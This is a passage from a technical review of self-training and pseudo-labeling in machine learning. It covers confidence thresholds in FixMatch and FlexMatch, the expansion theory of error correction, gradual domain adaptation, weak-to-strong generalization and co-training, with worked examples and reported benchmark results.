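Coverage sampling also helped networks that used no pseudo-labels, so its benefit isn't only a reduction in confirmation bias. When classes were unequal, though, it raised accuracy more with FixMatch (21 points) than with labels alone (10 points). On CIFAR-10 with 10 labels, Wen and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.17% to 76.65% by choosing photographs near the centers of clusters, and to 82.95% by also adding the early pseudo-labels.

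*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) applies active learning to reinforcement learning for language models, and identifies wrong pseudo-labels as the main cause of training collapse. It measures the value of a true label by how much it would change the training signal for the model's sampled answers. With a limited labeling budget, a selection score designed to find the errors most worth correcting worked well, while training still collapsed under the other strategies. Training on the chosen labels alone also produced strong gains.

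### Pretrained vision models

Researchers now often start from a vision model pretrained on millions of images. In 2018, Oliver and colleagues pretrained a network on labeled ImageNet photographs and then trained it on 4,000 labeled CIFAR-10 images. Its error was 12.09%, lower than that of any semi-supervised method they tested.

Pretraining hasn't removed the problem. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested CLIP and DINOv2, a model pretrained on images without labels, on six tasks with two amounts of labeled data for each. They chose the settings without using extra true labels. The figures below are average accuracies from training only small modules added to the models.

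| Training | CLIP | DINOv2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels only | 55.7% | 56.0% |
| Plain self-training | 54.7% | 52.9% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 47.6% |
| Self-training on labels pooled from several models | 60.5% | 61.2% |

The results behind these averages vary widely between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, plain self-training raised DINOv2's accuracy from 63.1% to 72.4%. In a separate test, the researchers first trained DINOv2 on true labels and then continued with SoftMatch, which gives confident pseudo-labels more weight. Accuracy fell from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures and from 54.0% to 50.1% on estimating distances. These drops show that self-training can harm a good model, but not whether the model became more confident in its wrong predictions.

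*ULFine* (2025) adapts a pretrained model to a dataset with classes of unequal size, and compares training only a new final layer with lightly fine-tuning the model. Fine-tuning produced far fewer wrong pseudo-labels, but the model was more confident in the wrong ones, so they were more likely to pass a confidence threshold.

*CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) reports a similar problem in segmentation, the task of assigning a class to every pixel. A DINOv2 teacher gave 98% of pixels a confidence of at least 0.95. It was well calibrated overall but markedly overconfident on the remaining pixels. When a loose, adaptive threshold let many of these pixels into training, accuracy peaked early and then declined. The final score for overlap between predicted and true regions was 82.32, compared with 87.40 under a strict threshold. Tarubinga attributes the decline to confirmation bias.

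Some failures of self-training don't fit that description. In *Stability-Aware Self-Training for CLIP under Cross-Modal Anchoring Mismatch*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a simple pseudo-labeling method with two true labels per class beat the original CLIP model on five datasets but scored lower on textures, at 37.10% against 43.24%. They point to predictions that keep switching classes from one epoch to the next, which is almost the opposite of an entrenched mistake. Their own method favors stable predictions and scored 63.35% on textures.

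The number of true labels still has a large effect on error. In *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested FixMatch with pretrained networks on STL-10, another ten-class image dataset. Its error was 18.82% with 40 labels and 6.01% with 100. They also put back into training some of the images that three semi-supervised methods had rejected for low confidence. Using these images with their original pseudo-labels gave worse results than leaving them out, but the error fell when a second network corrected the labels first.

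## When does self-training correct errors instead of repeating them?

A student can become more accurate than the labels it learned from if copying the wrong labels would also make it misclassify many correctly labeled examples. Most theory about this assumes that inputs in the same cluster usually belong to the same class (the cluster assumption).

Suppose ten similar photographs all show cats, and the teacher has labeled eight of them "cat" and two "dog". A student that memorizes each photograph's label will repeat both mistakes. But if the student has to give similar photographs the same prediction, "cat" contradicts only two labels, while "dog" contradicts eight. Training therefore favors "cat", and accuracy rises from 80% to 100% without any new true labels. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the shared prediction gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, so the student also stays less certain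 than one that memorized the labels.

If the teacher gets eight of the ten wrong, the same constraint lowers accuracy from 20% to 0%. It also can't correct the two mislabeled photographs if they form a separate cluster with no correctly labeled photographs nearby.

### Expansion and input consistency

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, turned this intuition into a theorem that covers neural networks. They start with a set of allowed alterations to an image, such as crops or color changes followed by a very small change to the pixels. Two images are neighbors if some alteration of one matches some alteration of the other. The theorem uses these definitions:

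- **Expansion.** A class has (a, c)-expansion if every set V containing at most a fraction a of the class has a neighborhood N(V) that is at least c times as large, or that covers the whole class. In symbols, P(N(V)) ≥ min{c × P(V), 1}, where P is the share of the class.
- **Input consistency.** R is the share of inputs for which at least one allowed alteration changes the classifier's prediction. A perfectly consistent classifier has R = 0.
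- **Separation.** μ is an upper limit on R for a classifier that always gives the true class. It is small if images from different classes are rarely neighbors.

Let ā be the largest share of any class that the teacher mislabels. Wei and colleagues assume that ā is below 1/3 and that sets up to this size expand by a factor of more than 3. They then define c as that factor or 1/ā, whichever is smaller. The student minimizes

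(c + 1)/(c − 1) × disagreement with the pseudo-labels + 2c/(c − 1) × R,

and its error rate on the true labels satisfies

student's error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × teacher's error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ.

In the cat example, the two mislabeled photographs have a neighborhood of ten, so c is 5. If every class looks like this and no classes touch, the theorem guarantees that the student's error is at most half the teacher's, or 10%. The student's actual error is zero, so the bound is loose. If c were 3, the theorem would not guarantee any improvement.

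The proof is a counting argument and is simplest for a perfectly consistent student. If the student copies a set of wrong labels, it must also misclassify the neighbors of those examples, many of which have correct labels. Once the copied set is larger than the teacher's error divided by (c − 1), these correctly labeled neighbors outnumber the copied examples, so copying creates more disagreements with the teacher's labels than it avoids. The same limit applies to new mistakes on correctly labeled examples, which explains the 2 in the bound.

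The expansion assumption fails when errors fill a whole cluster. Suppose the teacher labels every photograph of a curled-up dog "cat", and these photographs have no neighbors among those of other dogs. The neighborhood of the mislabeled set is then the set itself, so it expands by a factor of 1. The classes can still be well separated, and a student that copies every mistake can be perfectly consistent. Stronger alterations could connect the curled-up dogs to other dogs, and Wei and colleagues suggest this is partly why strong data augmentation works so well. But if the alterations also make dogs look like cats, μ rises and the guarantee weakens.

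Checking whether real photographs meet the condition is hard. Wei and colleagues proved that one simple mathematical distribution has an expansion factor of 6 for sets of up to 16% of a class. They also searched the output of an image generator and found misclassified images with correctly classified neighbors. The nearest images in a sample of 100,000 were much further away than these neighbors, so the student has to generalize between examples that aren't neighbors in the training data. These cases are illustrative and don't measure c for real photographs. The theorem also describes the student with the lowest possible loss, which ordinary training may not find.

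Similar expansion conditions appeared earlier in the theory of co-training, in which two models label data for each other. The theory originally required the information used by one model to be independent of the information used by the other, given the true class.

### What happens when the starting model is bad

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied data that change over time. They trained a network to classify high school portraits by gender, using 2,000 labeled photographs from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other portraits from those years but only 75% on portraits from 1969 to 1973. They then tried several ways of using unlabeled portraits, including gradual self-training, which goes through the intervening years in order and uses the latest classifier to label each new batch. They ran a similar test with handwritten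 digits that rotate gradually from upright to about 60 degrees. The table gives accuracy on the final portraits and digits.

| Training | Rotating digits | Portraits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeled data only | 31.9% | 75.3% |
| Self-training on the final data only | 33.0% | 76.9% |
| Self-training on all unlabeled data at once | 38.0% | 78.9% |
| Gradual self-training | 87.9% | 83.8% |

The gradual method works because a good classifier leaves a margin between its boundary and most of the data. If each example moves by less than the margin, the old classifier still labels it correctly, and the student can learn a new boundary with a new margin. Kumar and colleagues also tried gradually increasing the proportion of fully rotated digits instead of gradually rotating each digit. Accuracy was only 33.5%, because each rotated digit still changed by the full angle in one step.

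For linear classifiers, they prove that after one shift

new loss ≤ 2/(1 − ρR) × old loss + α* + a sampling term.

Here ρ is the furthest any example has to move, and α* is the lowest loss any allowed classifier could reach on the new data. R is now a limit on the size of the weights, which makes the margin 1/R. The sampling term shrinks as unlabeled data grows.

Since the old loss is multiplied by at least 2, errors in the starting model can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which this happens even with unlimited unlabeled data. In the worst case, by their formula, a starting loss of 1% can reach 50% after 14 shifts. But if each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud and the starting classifier is close enough to the best one, gradual self-training with unlimited data recovers the best classifier exactly.

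The method also needs hard labels and regularization. In a separate run on the rotating digits, accuracy was 83.8% with both, 44.1% with soft labels and 45.8% without regularization. Soft labels already match the model's predictions, so training on them doesn't change it, as in the logistic example earlier. Without regularization, a linear model can reduce its loss by multiplying all its weights by a large number. Its predicted classes stay the same, but it becomes more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones. A limit on the size of the weights prevents this, so the model has to move its decision boundary to reduce the loss.

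Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied models that rely on a misleading clue. They colored handwritten digits so that color usually matched the digit in the labeled data but was random in the unlabeled data. When color matched the digit 95% of the time in the labeled data, self-training raised accuracy on the unlabeled data from 82% to 91%. When it matched 97% of the time, the starting model relied more on color, and self-training lowered accuracy from 72% to 67%.

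A small calculation shows how the same method can have opposite effects. For two classes, Chen and colleagues use the loss e^(−|s|), where s is the model's score and values far from zero mean high confidence. Suppose color randomly adds 1 to s or subtracts 1 from it.

| Score from shape | Loss without color | Average loss with color |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

If shape already clearly indicates the label, color increases the average loss, so training reduces color's weight. If shape doesn't indicate the label, color lowers the loss by making the model more confident, so training increases color's weight.

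Chen and colleagues prove that self-training removes the misleading feature from a linear classifier if the classes are well separated and the classifier starts out fairly accurate without relying too much on that feature. High accuracy alone isn't enough. If most predictions are correct and almost certain, they barely change the weights, and a few uncertain examples can still make the classifier rely more on the misleading feature.

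### Strong students with weak teachers

In these analyses, the student mostly improves by using patterns in the unlabeled data. A pretrained student may also have learned more about the task than its teacher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with language models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model in place of the human supervisors.

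They trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. They also trained the larger model on true labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was

performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy).

For example, if the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

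The students were almost always more accurate than their teachers. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered over half the gap, but they recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, as the student began to fit the teacher's mistakes.

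To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that gives weight to the student's own predictions. It is equivalent to training on the target

(1 − α) × teacher's probability + α × student's hard label.

For the largest students, α rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. All the tasks had two equally common classes, so the program set the hard-label threshold to put half of each batch in each class.

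Suppose the teacher gives "true" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 0.3. If 0.9 is above the threshold, the student's hard label is 1, and at α = 0.75 the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. When α is at least 0.75, the target is on the same side of 0.5 as the student's hard label, whatever the teacher's probability is.

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered, from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, and in a few cases it agreed with the true labels more often than with the labels it had trained on.

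Burns and colleagues' result shows that training a model on its own confident predictions is not always harmful. Their loss term pushes the student toward its own hard labels, as pseudo-labeling does. In Arazo and colleagues' experiments, the network had learned the task from a few hundred labels and its own guesses. But Burns and colleagues' student had already learned a lot from pretraining, so it was often right when it disagreed with the teacher. On a two-class task, replacing the teacher's labels with the student's makes the labels more accurate if the student is right in more than half of their disagreements.

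The benefit of the extra term depended on how much more capable the student was than the teacher. It helped little when the two were close, and it slightly reduced accuracy for smaller students. Simply rewarding confident predictions generally worked less well, and did harm when the classes were very unequal in size or the program didn't balance them. Burns and colleagues also point out that their models were pretrained on a great deal of human writing, so knowledge beyond the human level might be harder to bring out. Human mistakes might also be easier for a student to imitate than a small model's mistakes.

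Later theory connects these results to expansion. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a student corrects its teacher when it can't fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors. Their example is a teacher that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, including its mistakes. A student that uses a pretrained representation of the whole text does better than the rule, because a mislabeled review resembles many correctly labeled ones. Their theory only requires the student to give most examples the same label as most of their neighbors, whereas Wei and colleagues require it to be consistent under every possible alteration. They show that researchers can check their version of expansion on a finite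 dataset, and their limited experiments suggest that it holds in practice.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces expansion to examples that contain both a pattern the teacher can recognize and a harder one that only the student can learn. The teacher labels these examples correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can then learn the hard pattern from them. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's accuracy and calibration, and concludes that the teacher needs to be accurate and well calibrated and that the student shouldn't train for too long. Experiments with language models and smaller networks support these conclusions. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's loss is lower than the teacher's by at least the amount they disagree. This result depends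 on the assumptions, since a bad student also disagrees with its teacher.

### Using the teacher to estimate the student's errors

If some labeled data are available, the teacher can do a different job. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *Residual-as-Teacher*, use it to estimate the student's errors instead of supplying labels. Their setup has labeled source data and unlabeled target data, which may contain a different mix of inputs. They repeat these steps:

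1. Compare the student's predictions with the true labels on the source data.
2. Train the teacher to predict the differences, called residuals.
3. Use the teacher to estimate the student's errors on the target data.
4. Adjust the student's predictions to reduce those errors, and refit the student to the adjusted predictions.

Suppose the correct value is 10 and the teacher is biased so that it captures only half of any pattern it learns. If the teacher supplies labels, it gives 5, and the student learns 5 however much data it has. Suppose instead that the teacher estimates the residual, which is the difference between the correct value and the student's prediction. A student that starts at 0 has a residual of 10, which the teacher estimates as 5, so the student moves to 5. The residual is now 5, the teacher estimates 2.5, and the student moves to 7.5, then 8.75, and so on toward 10. But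 if the teacher can't detect a pattern at all, it estimates a residual of zero and the student's mistake remains.

Yamamoto and Wainwright prove a version of this for kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves and shrinks them toward zero. They construct a family of problems with a fixed teacher bias in which matching the teacher's predictions leaves a constant amount of error, regardless of the sample size or the student's tuning. If the student uses residuals and is suitably tuned, the error approaches zero at the fastest rate any method could achieve, apart from a constant factor. In one case where the source and target inputs are alike, having eight times as many labeled examples cuts the bound on the squared error to a quarter of its size.

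The true labels enter the calculation in every round, so this result doesn't mean that a model can correct itself without outside information. The method also assumes the relationship between inputs and labels is the same in the source and target data.

Yamamoto and Wainwright also tested the method on photographs from ten classes, with clean source images and distorted target images. They limited the teachers by giving their first layer only 4 or 16 units. When the distortion was strong, students trained with residuals had a lower loss than students trained to match the teacher, especially with the 4-unit teacher. When the distortion was mild, matching the teacher worked slightly better.

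## Do confidence thresholds keep wrong labels out?

A confidence threshold keeps out many wrong pseudo-labels, but mostly those predicted with low confidence. High-confidence mistakes still get through, and more of the remaining mistakes pass as training raises the model's confidence.

### FixMatch

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined a threshold with consistency regularization. Their program does the following with each unlabeled image:

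1. It makes a lightly altered copy by shifting the image slightly and, half the time, flipping it.
2. It runs the network on this copy and takes the most probable class as a hard pseudo-label.
3. It discards the label if the probability is below 0.95.
4. It makes a heavily altered copy, with random changes such as rotation and contrast, and blanks out a patch.
5. It trains the network to predict the label from the heavily altered copy.

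Each batch has 64 labeled and 448 unlabeled images, and the loss is

average loss on true labels + λ × (1/448) × total loss on accepted pseudo-labels,

with λ = 1. The program divides by 448 however many labels pass. Early in training few do, so the pseudo-labels have little weight, and this weight grows as the network becomes more confident. Lee had to program such an increase by hand.

The heavy alterations matter at least as much as the threshold. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.96 on the light copy, training on that same copy changes little, because the gap to the target is only 0.04. On the heavy copy, the probability might be 0.50, which leaves a gap of 0.50. When Sohn and colleagues used light alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then collapsed to 12%, close to guessing. *FlexMatch* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that plain pseudo-labeling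 with the same 0.95 threshold had an error of 46.49% on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, compared with 4.86% for FixMatch.

The table gives Sohn and colleagues' own error rates on CIFAR-10. The labels-only networks also trained on heavily altered images.

| True labels | Labels only | FixMatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 64.53% | 11.39% |
| 250 | 41.92% | 5.07% |
| 4,000 | 13.64% | 4.31% |

With very few labels, results depend heavily on luck. Five runs on the same 40 labeled images, differing only in their random seeds, had error rates from 5.46% to 13.32%. With one label per class, accuracy ranged from 48.58% to 85.32% over 16 runs, with a median of 64.28%. Accuracy also depended on which images were labeled. The median was 78% when the labeled images were highly typical of their classes, but the network did no better than guessing when they were outliers. Sohn and colleagues ranked how typical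 the images were using networks trained on every label, so this isn't a practical way to choose which images to label.

### Quality and quantity

In an invented example, a network makes 10,000 predictions. A strict threshold keeps 6,000, of which 3% (180) are wrong, and a loose one keeps 9,000, of which 10% (900) are wrong. Of the 3,000 labels that only the loose threshold keeps, 720 are wrong, or 24%.

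The strict set can still be worse for training. It has 2,280 fewer correct labels, and the missing ones belong to photographs that are hard for the network to classify, from which it has the most to learn. The strict set may also contain very few examples of some classes.

The errors that pass a strict threshold may also be concentrated in one kind of example. Suppose the strict set includes 200 photographs of curled-up dogs, 150 labeled "cat" and 50 labeled "dog". A looser threshold adds 200 more, 20 labeled "cat" and 180 labeled "dog", which makes "dog" the majority label by 230 to 170. A student that has to give similar photographs the same prediction would learn "cat" from the strict set and "dog" from the loose one.

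Sohn and colleagues measured the real trade-off at the end of training, using one set of 250 labels on CIFAR-10.

| Threshold | Test error | Pseudo-labels kept | Share of those wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100.00% | 6.39% |
| 0.50 | 5.87% | 100.00% | 5.40% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.82% | 5.35% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.13% | 3.47% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 96.35% | 2.30% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.14% | 2.06% |

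They conclude that the quality of pseudo-labels matters more than their quantity. That seems right for the lower thresholds, but raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 removed over a third of the wrong labels without reducing the test error. The differences in test error among the highest thresholds are too small to rank them, since results with 250 labels typically varied by about 0.3 points between sets of labeled images.

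### Confident mistakes

At the end of that run, the 0.95 threshold rejected less than 2% of the unlabeled images, and about 3.4% of all the unlabeled images passed it with wrong labels. If the network was about as accurate on the unlabeled images as on the test images, roughly 70% of its remaining mistakes had passed the threshold. At 0.99, the same calculation gives 38%.

A fixed threshold becomes looser as a model's confidence rises, and confidence can rise without any gain in accuracy. This happens, for example, when all of a linear model's weights grow in proportion. Doubling the weights of a two-class logistic model turns a confidence of 0.85 into 0.97, so a threshold of 0.95 then admits every prediction whose confidence was above 0.81 before the change.

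FixMatch makes new pseudo-labels at every step, so in principle it can drop a wrong one later, as Yarowsky's algorithm could. But training on a wrong label raises the network's confidence in that label, so something else has to lower the confidence before FixMatch can drop it.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Liu and Liu (2025) write that correct and incorrect predictions in image segmentation overlap heavily at high confidence. They add that discarding uncertain pixels removes context the network needs. According to the summary of research in *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (2026), thresholds work in practice, but their theoretical justification is heuristic.

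### Separate thresholds and weights

A single threshold favors the classes that the network learns first. FlexMatch lowers it for the others. For each class c, the program counts the unlabeled images that the network has assigned to c with confidence above 0.95. It divides this count by the largest count for any class to get β_c, and sets

threshold for c = 0.95 × β_c / (2 − β_c).

If the leading class has 4,000 confident predictions and another has 2,000, β is 0.5 for the second class and its threshold is 0.32. If the second class had only 1,000, its threshold would be 0.14, which excludes almost no predictions when there are ten classes. Early in training, when most images have never passed 0.95, the program divides by the number of those images instead, so all the thresholds start near zero.

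This admits many doubtful labels but often helps. The table gives the lowest error at any checkpoint, averaged over three runs. STL-10 is the ten-class image dataset mentioned earlier, and SVHN contains photographs of house-number digits.

| Dataset and true labels | FixMatch | FlexMatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 40 | 7.47% | 4.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 400 | 46.42% | 39.94% |
| STL-10, 40 | 35.97% | 29.15% |
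| SVHN, 40 | 3.81% | 8.19% |
| SVHN, 1,000 | 1.96% | 6.72% |

Choosing the best checkpoint makes both methods look slightly better than they are. FixMatch also did better on CIFAR-10 here than in Sohn and colleagues' tests, perhaps because the 40 labeled images were different.

FlexMatch's main advantage seems to be that it learns the hard classes better. After 200,000 training steps on CIFAR-10, FixMatch was only 56.35% accurate and had learned half the classes poorly, while FlexMatch had reached 94.29%. I expect that selecting labels more strictly while keeping them evenly spread across classes would help too, but this comparison can't separate the two effects.

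The method fails on SVHN, where the classes are unequal in size. A rare class never gets as many confident predictions as a common one, even after the network has learned it well, so a low count can mean that a class is either rare or difficult. Zhang and colleagues think the low counts keep the thresholds for rare digits too low throughout training, so wrong labels keep getting in.

Confidence thresholds can keep wrong labels out if there are enough true labels to set them. *Imbalanced Semi-Supervised Learning via Label Refinement and Threshold Adjustment* (2024) splits the labeled data in half to learn thresholds that keep pseudo-label accuracy above a target in every class. With four labels per class, though, this leaves only two held-out examples per class, which is too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

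*Multimodal Medical Image Classification via Synergistic Learning Pre-training* (2025) describes FreeMatch as starting with a low threshold to speed up learning and raising it later to remove wrong labels. This at least partly offsets the model's growing confidence. SoftMatch replaces the cutoff with weights, so a doubtful label might count half as much as a confident one instead of being thrown away. Neither method keeps out a wrong label with a confidence of 0.99, which still gets through at nearly full weight.

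### Correcting class bias

Another approach adjusts the predictions before applying the threshold. Sohn and colleagues tested distribution alignment, which multiplies each class probability by

share of the class among true labels / average predicted probability of the class

and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose planes and ships are equally common among the true labels, but the network's average probabilities are 0.7 for "plane" and 0.3 for "ship". A prediction of 0.96 for "plane" becomes 0.91 and no longer passes the 0.95 threshold.

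Distribution alignment reduced FixMatch's error from 11.38% to 9.47% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, and from 49.95% to 40.14% on CIFAR-100 with 400. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, FixMatch didn't train well without it. The debiasing method of Wang and colleagues, described earlier, also uses a running average to reduce the model's bias toward favored classes. Distribution alignment assumes that the labeled and unlabeled images have the same mix of classes. If they don't, it will push correct predictions toward the wrong classes.

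How much the correction helps depends on its form. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty on unequal class totals to FixMatch, similar to the one Arazo and colleagues had used. This lowered the error on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels only from 7.47% to 7.16%, whereas FlexMatch's error was 4.97%.

### Uncertainty, negative labels and restarts

*In Defense of Pseudo-Labeling* (Rizve, Duarte and colleagues, 2021) adds a second test to the confidence threshold. The program runs the network ten times on each image, randomly switching off some units each time, and calculates the standard deviation of the resulting probabilities. It accepts a label only if the confidence is at least 0.7 and the standard deviation is at most 0.05. If half the runs give "cat" 0.95 and half give it 0.55, the average is 0.75, but the standard deviation is 0.20, so the program rejects the label.

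Images without an accepted label can still provide negative labels, which are classes the image does not show. A network may give "cat" and "dog" similar probabilities for a photograph but give "truck" a probability near zero, so "truck" can serve as a negative label. The loss for that label is −log(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "truck". Negative labels are easier to get right because, in a dataset with ten classes, nine are wrong for any image.

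The table shows how much each part contributed on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Error, 1,000 labels | Error, 4,000 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels only | 27.66% | 16.65% |
| All pseudo-labels | 22.60% | 12.94% |
| Confidence threshold | 16.50% | 10.02% |
| Confidence threshold with better calibration | 13.68% | 8.09% |
| Confidence and uncertainty thresholds | 9.46% | 6.64% |
| Both thresholds and negative labels | 8.14% | 6.36% |

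With 1,000 labels, 72.03% of the first round's pseudo-labels were correct. Selecting by confidence raised this to 77.44%, and adding the uncertainty test raised it to 94.87%, leaving 20,217 pseudo-labels. After ten rounds, the program accepted 93.12% of the pseudo-labels, but the accuracy of those it accepted had fallen to 90.29%. The number of wrong labels in training had grown from about 1,000 to about 4,400.

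One likely reason is that all ten runs use the same underlying weights. If the network has firmly learned to treat curled-up animals as cats, switching off a few units may not change its answer. Rizve and colleagues also chose their thresholds using 1,000 extra true labels, as many as the network trained on in the smaller test. But the results weren't very sensitive to the exact values, and the same uncertainty thresholds worked on other datasets.

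After each round, they also discarded the network, relabeled all the unlabeled images and trained a new network from random weights. The new network wasn't trained on the mistakes from earlier rounds, so it may learn something different, but it will still learn any errors in the current labels. When Kamabattula and colleagues trained new networks on self-made labels, 20% of which were wrong, the networks reproduced most of the errors. Restarts therefore need to be combined with better labels. The comparison above doesn't include a version without restarts, so it is unclear how much the restarts helped.

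Liu, He and Liu (2026), in *CoVar*, look at how the network divides the remaining probability among the other classes. In simplified form, they score a prediction by

−log p + (K − 1)² × v / (2(1 − p)),

where p is the confidence, K is the number of classes and v is the variance of the other classes' probabilities. Lower scores suggest more reliable labels. With ten classes and a confidence of 0.7, the score is 0.36 if the other 0.3 is evenly spread, but 1.56 if it all belongs to one rival. This seems useful for confusions between similar classes such as cats and dogs.

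CoVar's score does little to exclude wrong predictions made with very high confidence. At a confidence of 0.99, the score is only 0.05 even if one other class has all the remaining probability. The score is derived from entropy minimization, so it identifies low-loss predictions, which may be wrong. In practice, CoVar compares predictions within a batch instead of applying a fixed cutoff to this score. Liu and colleagues report clear gains in segmentation and competitive or better results in classification.

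A rule from the task can catch mistakes even when the model is confident in them. In the database-matching task described earlier, every entry has at most one true match. Ding and colleagues used this rule to choose the best set of one-to-one matches, so no entry had more than one match. Wrong pairs could still pass if they were one-to-one.

### Recent comparisons

*Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) compares the methods when some unlabeled examples come from classes missing from the labeled data. The table gives accuracy in one of the paper's tests at the lowest and highest levels of these examples.

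| Method | Lowest level | Highest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True labels only | 42.2% | 42.2% |
| Plain pseudo-labeling | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| FixMatch | 44.1% | 17.6% |
| FlexMatch | 44.3% | 31.7% |
| FreeMatch | 45.5% | 35.4% |
| SoftMatch | 45.5% | 40.8% |

The newer methods degraded much less than FixMatch, but at the highest level all of them did worse than training on the labeled data alone. Plain pseudo-labeling lost little, probably because it had little effect to begin with.

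Results on pretrained vision models are mixed too. Zhang and colleagues included FlexMatch and SoftMatch in the 2025 tests of CLIP and DINOv2 described earlier. On CLIP, FlexMatch averaged 56.2% and SoftMatch 59.7%, compared with 55.7% for training on true labels only. On DINOv2, they averaged 48.6% and 50.2%, well below the 56.0% for training on true labels only. Plain self-training, which kept every pseudo-label, outperformed both methods on DINOv2.

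Self-training on labels pooled from several models had the best average results in those tests, and it also uses no threshold. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned both models in two ways and averaged the hard labels from the four resulting networks. If three networks predict "cat" and one predicts "dog", the pseudo-label is 0.75 cat and 0.25 dog. Each network's label has equal weight, so an overconfident network can't dominate.

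## Can two models correct each other?

Two models can correct each other to the extent that they make different mistakes. If only one mislabels a photograph, the other can supply the right label. If both make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong label look reliable.

### Co-training

Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to find course home pages on the websites of university computer science departments. They had two kinds of information about each page, which they call views: the words on the page itself, and the words in links that point to it from other pages. Their program works as follows:

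1. It trains one classifier on the words of the labeled pages and another on the words in the links to them.
2. It runs both classifiers on a pool of 75 unlabeled pages.
3. For each classifier, it takes the page most confidently labeled "course" and the three most confidently labeled "not course".
4. It adds these pages and their labels to the training set that both classifiers share, refills the pool and repeats the process, 30 times in all.

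Suppose a course page has unusual text, but a link to it contains the word "homework". The link classifier can label the page correctly, and the page classifier can then learn from the page's text.

The dataset had 1,051 pages, 22% of them course pages, and each run started with 12 labels. The table gives average error rates on held-out pages over five runs. The combined classifier multiplies the probabilities from the other two.

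| Training | Page words | Link words | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 labeled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

The link classifier improved little, perhaps because links contain few words. Blum and Mitchell didn't compare co-training with a single classifier trained on its own labels, so these results don't show how much of the gain came from having two views.

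### Why independent views help

Blum and Mitchell also proved a theorem about co-training, which has two main conditions:

- **Each view is sufficient.** With enough labeled data, a classifier could learn the correct class from either view alone.
- **The views are independent given the label.** Among course pages, the words in the links give no information about the words on the page, and the same is true among the other pages.

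Under these conditions, training can start with a classifier that uses one view and is only slightly better than chance. Unlabeled data can then raise accuracy as high as desired, as long as the classifier for the second view can learn from randomly mislabeled examples.

For example, suppose 22% of pages are course pages, and a simple rule based on links labels 10% of all pages "course", half of them correctly. The rule finds only 23% of the course pages and wrongly includes 6% of the others. But because the views are independent, the course pages it finds have the same mix of words as course pages in general, and the pages it wrongly includes are typical of the other pages. A word that is more common on course pages will therefore also be more common on the pages labeled "course", and the page classifier can learn it. The proof requires only that

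share of course pages missed + share of other pages wrongly included < 1,

and here the sum is 0.77 + 0.06, or about 0.84 before rounding.

When the two classifiers are independent, the mistakes of one act as random errors in the other's training data. These are usually harder for a model to learn than its own mistakes, which it trains on in ordinary self-training.

Real views are rarely independent. Blum and Mitchell call independence somewhat plausible for web pages, since different people write the page and the links to it. But they add that their theorem can be read as showing why the assumption "is not really so plausible after all", presumably because the result is so strong given how little it starts from. Later theory replaced independence with the weaker expansion condition described earlier.

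### What agreement is worth

Suppose two classifiers choose between two classes, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of examples and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of examples, and about 1.2% (1/82) of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they make exactly the same errors, they agree on every example and 10% of the labels are wrong, so the second classifier corrects none of the first one's errors.

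| Share of examples both get wrong | Share on which they agree | Wrong labels among those |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (independent errors) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 90% | 5.6% |
| 10% (identical errors) | 100% | 10% |

Each classifier is 90% accurate in every row. Agreement rises down the table only because the classifiers share more mistakes, so rising agreement during training isn't evidence of rising accuracy.

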